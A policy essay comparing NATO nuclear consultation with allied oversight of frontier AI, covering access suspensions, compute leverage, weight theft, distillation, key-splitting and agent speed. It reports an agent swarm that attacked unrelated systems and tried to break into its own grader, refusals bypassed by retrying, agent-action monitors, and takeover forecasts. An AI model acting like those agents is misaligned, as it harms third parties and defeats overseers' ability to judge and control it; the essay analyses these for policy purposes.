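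The June suspension suggests that a delay with no known end does more damage than a few weeks of lost sales. During the suspension, FutureSearch kept its median forecast of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion, because the order did not affect the company's other models. But it lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 from about 88 to 78 per cent. These are one forecaster's numbers, and the offering went ahead in November. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the government might take similar action again, which could seriously harm the company's reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A 14-day hold known in advance would presumably worry investors less.

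Companies may also resist fixed delays. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) mentions reports that some technology companies lobbied against an earlier version of the June executive order that allowed more time for testing before release. They would probably object least to consultation during the existing 30-day government review, because it would add no delay.

### What allies can offer or withhold

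Trade also gives allies bargaining power. A non-nuclear member of NATO could deny the United States bases or airspace, but it did not buy warheads and had little to do with making them. Allies today supply parts of the hardware AI runs on, pay for the models and regulate the markets where companies sell them.

Chip-making equipment, such as ASML's machines, is the best-known example of what allies supply. Europe, Japan and South Korea also provide the American industry with optics, measuring instruments, wafers and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, according to Brookings. Leicht imagines a bargain in which allies keep supplying these products only to the United States and its partners, and can buy some of the finished chips in return. Allies could back this bargain by threatening to limit the supply or, in the extreme case, to sell some of it to China.

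Brookings advises allies against using the products they supply as leverage over the United States, because that would invite a confrontation. Washington could respond by putting conditions on sales of advanced chips, tightening the terms of cloud contracts or using security relationships to discourage allies from acting together. American export rules already cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. A cutoff would also take effect slowly. If an ally stopped shipping chip-making machines today, the United States would have fewer new chips later on, but existing data centres would keep running.

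In June this bargaining power made no visible difference. In public accounts of the dispute, no ally threatened to withhold equipment. The EU joined Pax Silica late that month, while the United States was still restricting European access to Anthropic's models, according to Axios. If any European government asked for access in return for joining, it did not get that access before the EU joined.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. A company with a turnover of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion, about three times the deferred revenue in the example above.

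These powers took effect seven weeks after the June order, so that episode could not test them. They would have been of limited use anyway, because the EU wanted access to a model, and the power to keep models out of Europe only helps if officials in Washington worry about losing European customers. The power to evaluate seems more valuable for consultation, since it lets the Commission obtain information about a model without asking the US government. But it does not cover models that a developer never offers in Europe, and a developer that disliked the scrutiny could delay releasing its models there. Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, but describes regulation without independent capability as "dependence management".

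Companies that want to keep their foreign customers may speak up in Washington for allies. Chatham House suggests that countries negotiate as a bloc and appeal to the interest they share with AI companies in trust and stability. But customers' threats to leave are credible only if they have an alternative. Fortune (2026) wrote that foreign customers might gradually switch to domestic models, but that Europe had "no real answer" to the American ones.

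In June the companies pressed the government to restore access. Anthropic met Commerce Department officials on the Monday after the order, and security experts from Nvidia and Adobe were among those who signed an open letter against the curbs. This probably helped, but the government relented only after it could point to progress on security. According to TechSpot, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones.

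Foreign users also happened to benefit because Anthropic could not separate them from Americans. It lost all its Fable customers at once, which gave it a strong reason to settle quickly. If developers learn to verify nationality, a future order could cut off foreigners alone. The developer would then lose only part of its revenue, and American customers would have no reason to complain.

The biggest weakness of all this bargaining power may be that the people making the decision did not think about it. Leicht (2026), writing in *The Moonshot* days after the order, argues that officials had a domestic cybersecurity problem, reached for export controls as the strongest tool available at short notice, and never seriously considered the effect on allies. In his view, allied governments that protested as if the order were about them had misunderstood it. If he is right, even a modest duty to consult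 would have helped, because an official would have had to ask how the order would affect allies' hospitals and cyber agencies before the letter went out.

### Data centres in return for equal access

The most developed proposal for using commercial leverage is Leicht's "compute-for-access". Developers are short of computing capacity for inference (running trained models for users). Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are making it harder to build more there. An ally could offer a site and fast approval in return for the developer's written promise that any model it sells on the American market will also be available on the ally's.

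The offer is attractive only if the country can deliver quickly. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a large data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build, so a country would need to deliver something like a gigawatt within one to two years. He advises allies to sign with the companies rather than the US government, which might break a deal over an unrelated dispute. Companies that had invested heavily abroad would also have a reason to lobby Washington for an exemption whenever it considered restricting access.

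The proposal is largely untested. Leicht's best example is a data-centre project in Norway, where OpenAI has partly withdrawn and Microsoft has taken over. The United Arab Emirates also hosts American-backed data centres, but it struggled even to get permission to import the chips and was in no position to ask for guaranteed access as well.

Leicht's interviewer, Tom Reed, raised the objection that companies would be powerless if the US government decided to stop them in an emergency. Leicht called the June suspension a "red herring" because nobody in any country could use Fable, so British customers were no worse off than American ones. This was accurate when he said it on 19 June, but equal access guarantees little, since a government can satisfy it by cutting everyone off. For Mythos 5, that equality ended a week later, when American organisations regained access before foreign ones.

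Leicht makes an exception for restricted models like Mythos, for which he thinks an ally's security would matter more than its data centres. Organisations that wanted access would have to meet standards, probably set in Washington, for their cyber defences and their ties to China. This arrangement is plausible, but it leaves Washington to decide which allied organisations are safe enough. Leicht is also more pessimistic in *The Moonshot* than in the interview, writing that no interdependence or economic incentive truly binds the current administration. That would undermine his own proposal as well as everyone else's.

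Even a successful deal would only secure the supply of a commercial product. Leicht concedes that equal access for governments would be much harder to negotiate, because it concerns national security. Customers have some claim to hear about price rises and withdrawals, but their commercial leverage is weakest on the decisions that most resemble nuclear use. A purchase gives an ally no say in whether the United States uses a model to attack another country's power grid.

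### Building an alternative

Allies would have more influence if they could manage, at least for a while, without American models. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) proposes a relatively cheap way to do this, called "AI latency". A latent nuclear power is a country that has no nuclear weapons but could build them fairly quickly. Japan is one example, because it has a large civilian nuclear industry and stocks of separated plutonium. Europe would similarly keep the ability to build a good-enough AI model in a crisis, without trying to match frontier models in normal times.

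Ward-Jackson and McBride's plan begins with a permanent institution that practises adapting the best models with public weights, as a state-backed programme in Singapore already does. Participating countries would also share data and computers and train specialists in every stage of building a model. Their governments would buy some open-source software and rehearse switching between models. They would also agree in advance which events should set off a rapid build-up, such as sudden export restrictions or the loss of a service that critical sectors use. Ward-Jackson and McBride want this agreement to be something like NATO's Article 5, because they expect paralysis if members have to argue during the crisis about whether to act.

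They do not estimate the cost of AI latency. They cite a cost only for the alternative they reject, a fully independent European digital industry, which would take an estimated $300 billion and a decade of sustained investment.

The June order came a month after their article and was the kind of event they had in mind. Access returned less than three weeks later, too soon for a group with such a plan to have trained a new model, but the group could have moved important services to a substitute it had already prepared. That would have made the allies less desperate and perhaps given them more weight in the talks at Évian, but the substitute would not have had Mythos's capabilities. The comparison with nuclear latency fails here because even a crude atomic bomb is a powerful deterrent, while a second-rate model may lose every contest with a first-rate one.

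In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht raises further doubts about second-best models. A government that has put a few hundred million into a national developer may keep waiting for it to catch up and delay signing the import deals it needs. It may also push its civil service and companies to use the weaker product. Open models may also be unreliable, since developers may stop publishing the best ones for commercial or security reasons. But Leicht accepts that European allies could jointly keep a company like Mistral as a fallback in case the United States cut them off completely, which is close to what Ward-Jackson and McBride want.

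The more ambitious option is to build a frontier model together. *A Blueprint* argues that a partnership of middle-sized countries could do this by pooling computers, data and researchers. It finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Proponents of the partnership think it would be useful even if it did not take the lead, because a strong second-rank model would make members less dependent and give them more influence over international rules.

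The proponents expect the hardware for a leading cluster to cost about $21 billion by 2028 and a single leading training run to cost $6.6 billion, though they warn that the method behind these figures has significant limitations. Leicht puts the cost of a competitive project at about $500 billion over four years, more than half of it for roughly 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and their data centres. The estimates differ largely because Leicht counts everything a frontier company does over four years, including its failed experiments and the AI agents that write its code. He admits that his numbers could be far off, but a budget that covers only one cluster and one training run is surely too low for a project that has to stay competitive.

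Europe's progress so far does not suggest it could move fast enough. *A Blueprint* expected five European "gigafactories", with more than 100,000 AI chips each, by 2027. Brookings reports that the Commission opened the tender for such sites only on 30 July 2026, with up to €10 billion of public money.

The partnership would also need American technology while it tried to become independent of America. *A Blueprint* acknowledges in a note that its plan assumes continued access to advanced chips, many of which American companies sell. Leicht adds that engineers would want American coding agents, at least at the start. The US government could refuse access to both, or offer one member, such as Britain, a separate deal to leave. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, and told 80,000 Hours that he expects the project not to happen.

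A serious attempt might make consultation harder in the meantime, since American companies would be even less willing to share their plans with governments that were funding a competitor. Preparing a fallback would provoke the companies less, and allies could begin by rehearsing on computers they already have. The joint project gets more expensive the longer they wait, and Leicht thinks a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion.

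## Model weights can be copied

The fourth premise was that copies of the object can be counted and are held in custody, so a refusal to use them is binding. If Belgium grounds its aircraft, the bombs its crews would have carried stay in their vault until the United States finds another way to deliver them. Shutting down a data centre in Belgium, by contrast, stops only the copies of a model running there, and the developer can start more elsewhere from the same file.

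The file that holds a model's weights is small for something so valuable. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A line that carries 10 billion bits a second can move it in a little over 13 minutes. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), and would take about 37 minutes. Storing each weight in two bytes would double these times to about 27 and 75 minutes.

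Because model weights can be copied, Washington could often get around an ally's refusal by running the model somewhere else. It might also ignore the refusal if a rival had an equally capable model and restraint seemed too dangerous. The longer the United States keeps a capability to itself, the later that pressure would arise.

### Four ways to lose control of a model

A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft, whereas a stolen bomb would be missing from its vault. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to keep determined states from stealing weights. The companies seem to agree that the threat is serious. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes their recruitment of people from American intelligence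 agencies. These sources don't show that a foreign state has the weights of a leading American model, but a successful thief would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

Developers also give weights away, and the safeguards that remain in the published copies are often weak. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, testers at Britain's AI Security Institute got past the refusals by trying again a few times, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

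American as well as Chinese developers release weights deliberately. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a major American laboratory resumed publishing weights over the summer, and that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly did not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If so, a promise to consult allies during those reviews would not apply to the release of weights, the one deployment decision that nobody can reverse.

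Rivals can also imitate a model through distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so the accounts may have been hard to tell from those of ordinary customers. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways round its access restrictions. In September 2026, three US agencies said that six firms based in China had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

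Outsiders can also imitate a model by training their own on its answers, which is called distillation. The resulting model has different weights and is usually weaker. Guarding the original weights does not prevent distillation, because the imitator needs only the answers, which the developer sells. But outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query. A model that the US government kept on classified networks would be fairly safe from imitation, and a refusal to let it operate might stay effective for longer.

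Finally, other developers catch up through their own research. This is hard to separate from imitation, since Moonshot, which Anthropic accused of distillation, also made some of the strongest rival models.

### How far behind the open models are

The best available measure of catching up is how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as high as an open-weight model and the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Other estimates come from AISI, the research group Epoch AI, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Barry) gives Epoch's figure for hacking alone.

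| Source | Date in 2026 | Model and test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best open models since January, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | November | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days |
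| Raschka | December | Amazon Ergo, general ability | 175 days |

How open models compare with the frontier depends heavily on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that in July Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding. But a joint British and American evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models at hacking. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on tests with public ones. One plausible reason is that public questions end up in training data, which raises the scores of models trained on them.

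The lag is also measured from a proprietary model's release. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer used a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matched it four months after release, the measured lag would be four months but the developer's lead would have been seven. AISI says that past lags do not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability seen with Mythos in April.

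A refusal that covers only one model's weights therefore loses much of its force within months, so it works more like a delay than a ban. Suppose allies could stop an American agency from using a new hacking model in May. By the following January, on most of these estimates, both the agency and its target could download an open model about as good. The refusal might still matter a great deal, because many crises last only weeks, and because by January the agency would be using an old model against defenders who might have newer ones.

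### Counting chips instead

Model weights can't be used until someone loads them onto chips and supplies power and cooling. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, which states learned to control in the nuclear age. They propose that governments monitor chip shipments, keep inventories of chips and add a location function to the chips' built-in software. A building full of chips is much harder to hide or move than a copy of the weights, so a veto over deployment might be enforced by controlling the chips.

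A shortage of chips can limit even a developer with plenty of customers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions in July, three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Publishing the weights was a way round the shortage, since other companies could then run the model on their own machines. Similarly, an American developer that lost the use of an allied data centre could rent capacity from another company, if one had any to spare.

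The host country can shut down a data centre without a technical key, by ordering the grid operator to cut the power or sending police to the site. In nuclear terms, this is negative control over capacity. How much it restrains the United States depends on what share of capacity allies host and what Washington wants to do with the rest.

Suppose American developers have a fixed amount of computing to do, spread over all the data centres they use, and allies switch off a share *s* of the capacity. The work now takes 1/(1 − *s*) times as long:

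| Share switched off | Extra time the same work takes |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 900 per cent |

The United States has about three quarters of global AI compute. Even if allies hosted the entire remaining quarter and American developers used every chip in it, closing the allied sites would make the developers' work take a third longer. The actual delay must be shorter, because China has part of that quarter and others already use many of the remaining chips. Developers could also drop less urgent work first. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 19 per cent of its compute on serving customers, so it could make up for losing almost a fifth of its capacity by cutting off those customers.

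Allies would probably have to host at least half the capacity, and developers would need to have little to spare, for a shutdown to come close to a veto over large-scale use. A smaller share could still give allies bargaining power when Washington is in a race. If a quarter of the capacity were shut down, a six-month project would take eight months, a delay about as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release. Data-centre deals like those Leicht proposes could raise the allied share over several years, but a developer that feared a shutdown would put its most important work at home.

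Allies that host a country's compute have much less power to stop a single military operation. In one of AISI's tests, models attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.5 cost roughly $85. A real operation by an intelligence agency would cost much more but still use only a tiny part of the country's computing capacity, so allies would have to host practically all of that capacity to stop the operation by cutting power. A veto over compute therefore suits long training runs and mass use, but does little to prevent the cyber operation that most resembles a nuclear strike.

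AI systems also need less hardware over time to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year or less, and nobody can count and guard every gaming computer. Klyman and Piliero similarly conclude that governments can limit who builds the most advanced models, but that preventing their spread or misuse afterwards is nearly impossible.

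Hosting computing capacity can make a country a target, a risk that NATO members hosting nuclear weapons also face. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to consider sabotage, and in the extreme case missile strikes, against data centres that seem about to give one state dominance. They recommend building such sites far from cities, which is difficult in a country as densely populated as the Netherlands.

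### Splitting the key

Encryption might give allies some control over the weights after all. If the weights exist only in scrambled form, a copy is useless without the key, and the key is a short number that several governments can share. This is usually called threshold encryption. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a long random key.
2. A program splits the key into *n* shares, one for each party, so that any *m* of them can rebuild the key and fewer than *m* reveal nothing about it.
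3. The developer destroys the original key and every unencrypted copy of the weights.
4. When at least *m* parties agree to run the model, they send their shares to the machines that will run it.
5. Those machines rebuild the key, decrypt the weights and load them into the chips' memory.

The splitting uses a method based on school geometry that the cryptographer Adi Shamir devised in 1979. For example, three parties might share the key 7 so that any two of them can open the lock. The program uses a straight line that has height 7 at zero and rises by 3 at each step, and gives the parties its heights at one, two and three, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two parties can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 7. One party has only one point, and lines through that point can have any height at zero. For a threshold of *m*, the program uses a curve that *m* points determine (a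 polynomial of degree *m* − 1). Real systems use very large whole numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

It takes *n* − *m* + 1 parties to block use by withholding their shares. With nine parties (*n*) and a threshold of six (*m*), any four can do so, because only five shares remain. No single ally has a veto unless *m* equals *n*, and then one lost share locks the model permanently. This resembles the American worry in 1969 that an enemy could paralyse NATO by destroying a single channel of consultation. In the nine-party case, six allies could also open the model without the United States, which Washington would be unlikely to accept. The designers could prevent this by adding a second lock whose key only the United States held.

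Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes such a scheme, with a threshold of two thirds of the founding members, but only "if technically feasible".

There is reason to doubt that splitting a decryption key among several parties gives them lasting control over a model, because chips need the decrypted weights to produce an answer. Once enough parties have sent their shares of the key, whoever controls the running machines may be able to save an unencrypted copy, which would work even if the parties later refused to send their shares. The codes for a nuclear bomb release only that bomb, whereas decrypting a model once can release every copy anyone ever makes of it. The risk is greater when a model serves users all day, because its weights stay decrypted the whole time, while a bomb stays locked for decades.

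The developer also has the unencrypted weights from the first day of training, before there is a finished model to lock. Allies would have to either trust the developer to delete them or apply their controls from the start of the training run.

### Hardware that hides the weights from its owner

Trusted hardware is supposed to solve this problem. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that decrypts data only inside itself and is designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading it. Before it receives any secrets, it sends a signed report identifying its chip and the program it is running. Through this exchange, called attestation, each ally's computer could check the report and release its key share only to a genuine chip running a program that answers questions and cannot export the weights.

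Nvidia has offered a product of this kind, which it calls confidential computing, on its data-centre chips since the H100 generation, and cloud companies rent out machines that use it. These machines help customers such as banks keep their cloud provider's staff from reading their data.

These hardware protections are much weaker against someone with tools and plenty of time alone with the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, using a device costing less than $1,000 that they placed between a server's processor and its memory. On Intel machines, they extracted the secret keys that sign the attestation reports, which also let them make unprotected Nvidia chips look protected. On AMD machines, they did not get the report-signing key, but they extracted keys from software running inside the protected area. Intel and AMD do not promise that their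 products will prevent physical attacks of this sort.

An ally would need that protection because the party it wants to restrain would own the building. The chipmakers are also mostly American, so an ally would have to trust that Washington had not ordered Nvidia or Intel to sign a special update. Jason Matheny, a former White House official whom Klyman and Piliero quote, has called for a "permissive action link for AI". The nuclear version kept allied crews from using bombs that Americans guarded. An allied lock on American AI would have to restrain the Americans guarding it, which is a harder engineering problem.

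Hastings-Woodhouse recommended in 2025 that a government AGI project set up a separate team to explore controls embedded in chips, which suggests that much work remained. Better tamper-proofing and chips that several countries inspect during manufacture might eventually allow a key-sharing agreement to give allies a veto over a determined American government. For now, allies should treat such an agreement as protection only against outside thieves and casual cheating.

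AI has made the cryptography less certain. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on 2 December 2026 US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical result that lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices, a type of mathematics used in newer encryption.

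Shamir's method is safe from such advances because a party with too few shares lacks the information needed to recover the secret by any method. The signatures on attestation reports and common ways of sending shares over a network lack this guarantee. The National Security Agency told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several cryptographic methods, including some that companies widely use to sign software, but did not say that anyone had broken them. It also warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. An encrypted model would be an obvious target, although it would be very old if the thief could not decrypt it for five years.

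### More custodians, more targets

Any arrangement that gives allies custody of a model's weights also gives thieves more places to steal them from. Forethought's own list of drawbacks to an international project includes this risk. In a small precedent from 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and someone posted them on the internet about a week later.

A thief needs to steal the weights from only one site to obtain the model. Suppose each site that runs the decrypted model has a 5 per cent chance of losing the weights to a thief in a given year, independently of the others. With nine sites in nine countries, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.95^9, or about 37 per cent.

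A key can be split so that a thief needs several shares to use it, whereas one stolen copy of a model's weights is enough. If nine parties each have an independent 5 per cent chance of losing their share, and a thief needs six, the chance of losing the key is about one in a million. Real thefts are not independent, because nine ministries may buy the same software with the same flaw. Assuming independence therefore probably makes the chance of losing the key look far too low, and the chance of losing at least one of nine copies too high. Still, spreading key shares among allies seems much less dangerous than spreading running copies.

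An agreement designed only to prevent theft would therefore give allies shares of the decryption key and keep the decrypted weights in as few buildings as possible, probably in the United States. This conflicts with giving allies a veto over compute, which requires much of the computing capacity to be on their soil. Allies that want to be able to shut the system down would have to accept a greater risk of theft, and the United States would have a reasonable security argument for refusing them.

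## The speed of decisions and of machine action

The fifth premise was that there is time to consult. People who doubt this about AI may be thinking of how long a decision can wait, how much a system does once it is running, or how quickly the technology improves between decisions. Nuclear weapons leave less time to decide than AI does, but AI systems do more after the decision and change faster before the next one.

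### How long a decision can wait

A missile launched from Russia would reach the United States in about half an hour, and one from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner. Detecting and confirming the launch uses up part of that time, so a president who wanted to retaliate before the missiles landed would have only minutes to decide. That is too little time to involve 30 other governments, whatever the procedure. President Eisenhower expected to consider British views in a war that broke out "in, so to speak, normal fashion", but said the United States would have to act at once after a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor.

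NATO's arguments about consultation mostly concerned slower wars, in which Soviet forces were advancing and a commander wanted to use a few nuclear weapons on the battlefield. That left more time to decide, but nobody could say how much. *The State of European Thinking about the NATO Tactical Nuclear Weapons Issue* (Rogers 1969), a memorandum from the US secretary of state to President Nixon, discusses small nuclear charges meant for blocking mountain passes. These work best if troops fire them early, so some allies wanted commanders to have the authority in advance, but the United States refused. The Nuclear Planning Group then studied how to shorten the release procedure, but the time needed to decide on a release was a major uncertainty that "cannot be quantified". The closest the ministers came to agreement was that NATO could not count on an early release and needed plans that worked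 without one.

Exercises showed that the messages were slow too. After WINTEX-75, American officials worried about how long a commander's request took to reach the Defence Planning Committee and the capitals, according to *No Annihilation Without Representation*. NATO therefore made time for consultation, mainly by starting it earlier. Commanders sent a warning, known as a Whiskey message, before the request itself, a Romeo message. By 1982 NATO's supreme commander in Europe was describing an even earlier notification, meant to get politicians thinking about giving permission.

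The sooner the NATO allies began consulting and the longer they talked, the more likely an enemy was to notice and perhaps strike first. In February 1983 the KGB told some of its stations abroad to look out for NATO's nuclear consultations. The Americans were about to deploy Pershing II missiles, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and Moscow wanted more warning.

Deploying a new AI model rarely involves a deadline like that of a nuclear use decision. Training takes weeks or months, the developer chooses when to begin, and no enemy is likely to destroy the model if its release slips by two weeks. Testing also takes time. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Allies told about a model when testing began could often form a view before the tests ended, without causing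 delay.

Decisions to train an AI model, release it or widen its permissions can usually wait a few weeks, so the premise that there is time to deliberate holds better for them than it did for nuclear use. Some decisions about AI are urgent, however. A government might want to shut off a model that was helping an attack in progress, and a planned cyber operation can have a deadline because the target may repair the flaw that the operation relies on. An agreement would need exceptions for such cases.

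### What happens after approval

In 1968, NATO's Secretary General asked members what consultation should settle, and his list included the timing and place of a strike and the type and number of weapons. Those details describe a nuclear strike fairly completely. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, starts with a goal and a set of permissions and works out the steps as it goes, so whoever approves its deployment doesn't know those steps in advance.

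AI agents also make a great many decisions. Anthropic analysed more than a billion that agents made in August 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's figures. That averages over 370 a second, or about 1.3 million during a one-hour meeting. Most were presumably trivial, like opening a file. Monitoring software checks actions before they take effect, and it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month. Other software reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, but only the 50 or so highest-priority ones go to a person.

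Running AI agents at full speed is, in nuclear terms, pre-delegation, the arrangement Washington refused for the mountain charges. Rogers warned that pre-delegation makes a prompt response certain but takes vital decisions out of the hands of political leaders, "where they belong". He also admitted that politicians could not control a fast-changing battlefield in detail, and that remote command of a naval battle was probably impractical because targets at sea appear and vanish quickly. With nuclear weapons this problem arose only in a few special cases, but anyone who runs agents at full speed has to accept it from the first day.

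AI agents have also taken steps that nobody ordered. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the software that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, adds that milder incidents of the same sort have happened across the industry, including at his own company. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

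If allied governments had approved the work those agents were doing, their approval would have covered the task but given them no information about the attacks. Nuclear planners worry about accidents and unauthorised launches, but they need not worry that a warhead will select a second target. Approving a deployment therefore settles much less than approving a strike, and allies would need to discuss what the agents may access, who monitors them and who can switch them off.

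An operator can stop an AI agent in the middle of a task, while nobody can call back a ballistic missile, so allies may get further chances to object to a deployment that lasts for months. Those chances are little help if the harm takes ten minutes, or if allies hear about it a week later.

The United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei (2026) welcomes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. U.S. allies might reasonably ask to be notified at least as quickly as China is. Some allies had a similar complaint in 1973, when the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other "urgent consultations" if nuclear war threatened. They thought the agreement ranked talks with Moscow above talks within NATO, and most of them had not been asked about the text.

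### How long a judgement lasts

NATO could take its time over nuclear policy. It spent two years on studies before it asked Britain and West Germany, in October 1968, to start drafting guidelines for first use, and the weapons changed little in that time. Frontier AI models already change faster, and the pace may increase because AI now does part of the work of building AI. If each model helps produce a better successor sooner, progress can keep accelerating. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and they call its extreme form, in which progress becomes far too fast for people to follow, an intelligence explosion.

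The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The company estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that the model did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the measured work ran entirely without people.

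Anthropic got this figure by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and models carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated each kind was. The result could be biased because Claude models were judging Claude's own contribution. Still, the rise since February is too large to dismiss as a grading error unless the grading changed a good deal.

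The share of research work done by AI differs from the resulting gain in speed. If the 26 per cent took no time, everything else took as long as before, and the tasks had to follow one another, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. At 90 per cent, it would go ten times as fast. Much of the argument about an intelligence explosion is about the remaining work. If experiments still need scarce chips, or projects still need human judgement, these will limit the speed of research however quickly the models write code.

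METR tried to measure the speed directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using internal data and, by Lorica's account, roughly 15 interviews with staff. Anthropic seemed to be improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

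The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the reasoning.

The range of METR's estimates matters more to a government than the midpoint. If the main estimate is right, a year's worth of progress at the old pace would now take six months. It would take about 11 months at the slow end of the range and just over four at the fast end. In the faster cases, allies who had planned to review an agreement every year would have to meet two or three times as often to keep up, and more often still if the pace kept rising.

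People who have looked at this evidence disagree widely about what comes next. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions from November. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, thought that AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz acknowledges that many people are sceptical, and METR's results partly support them, since much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work. Allies do not have to settle the dispute before they act, because an unnecessary review does them little harm.

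A judgement can be out of date by the time experts finish checking it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after that July date, when Anthropic had newer models. METR had far more access than a foreign ministry is likely to get, so allied governments should not expect to be quicker.

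### Making time

Developers can slow some of this down. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

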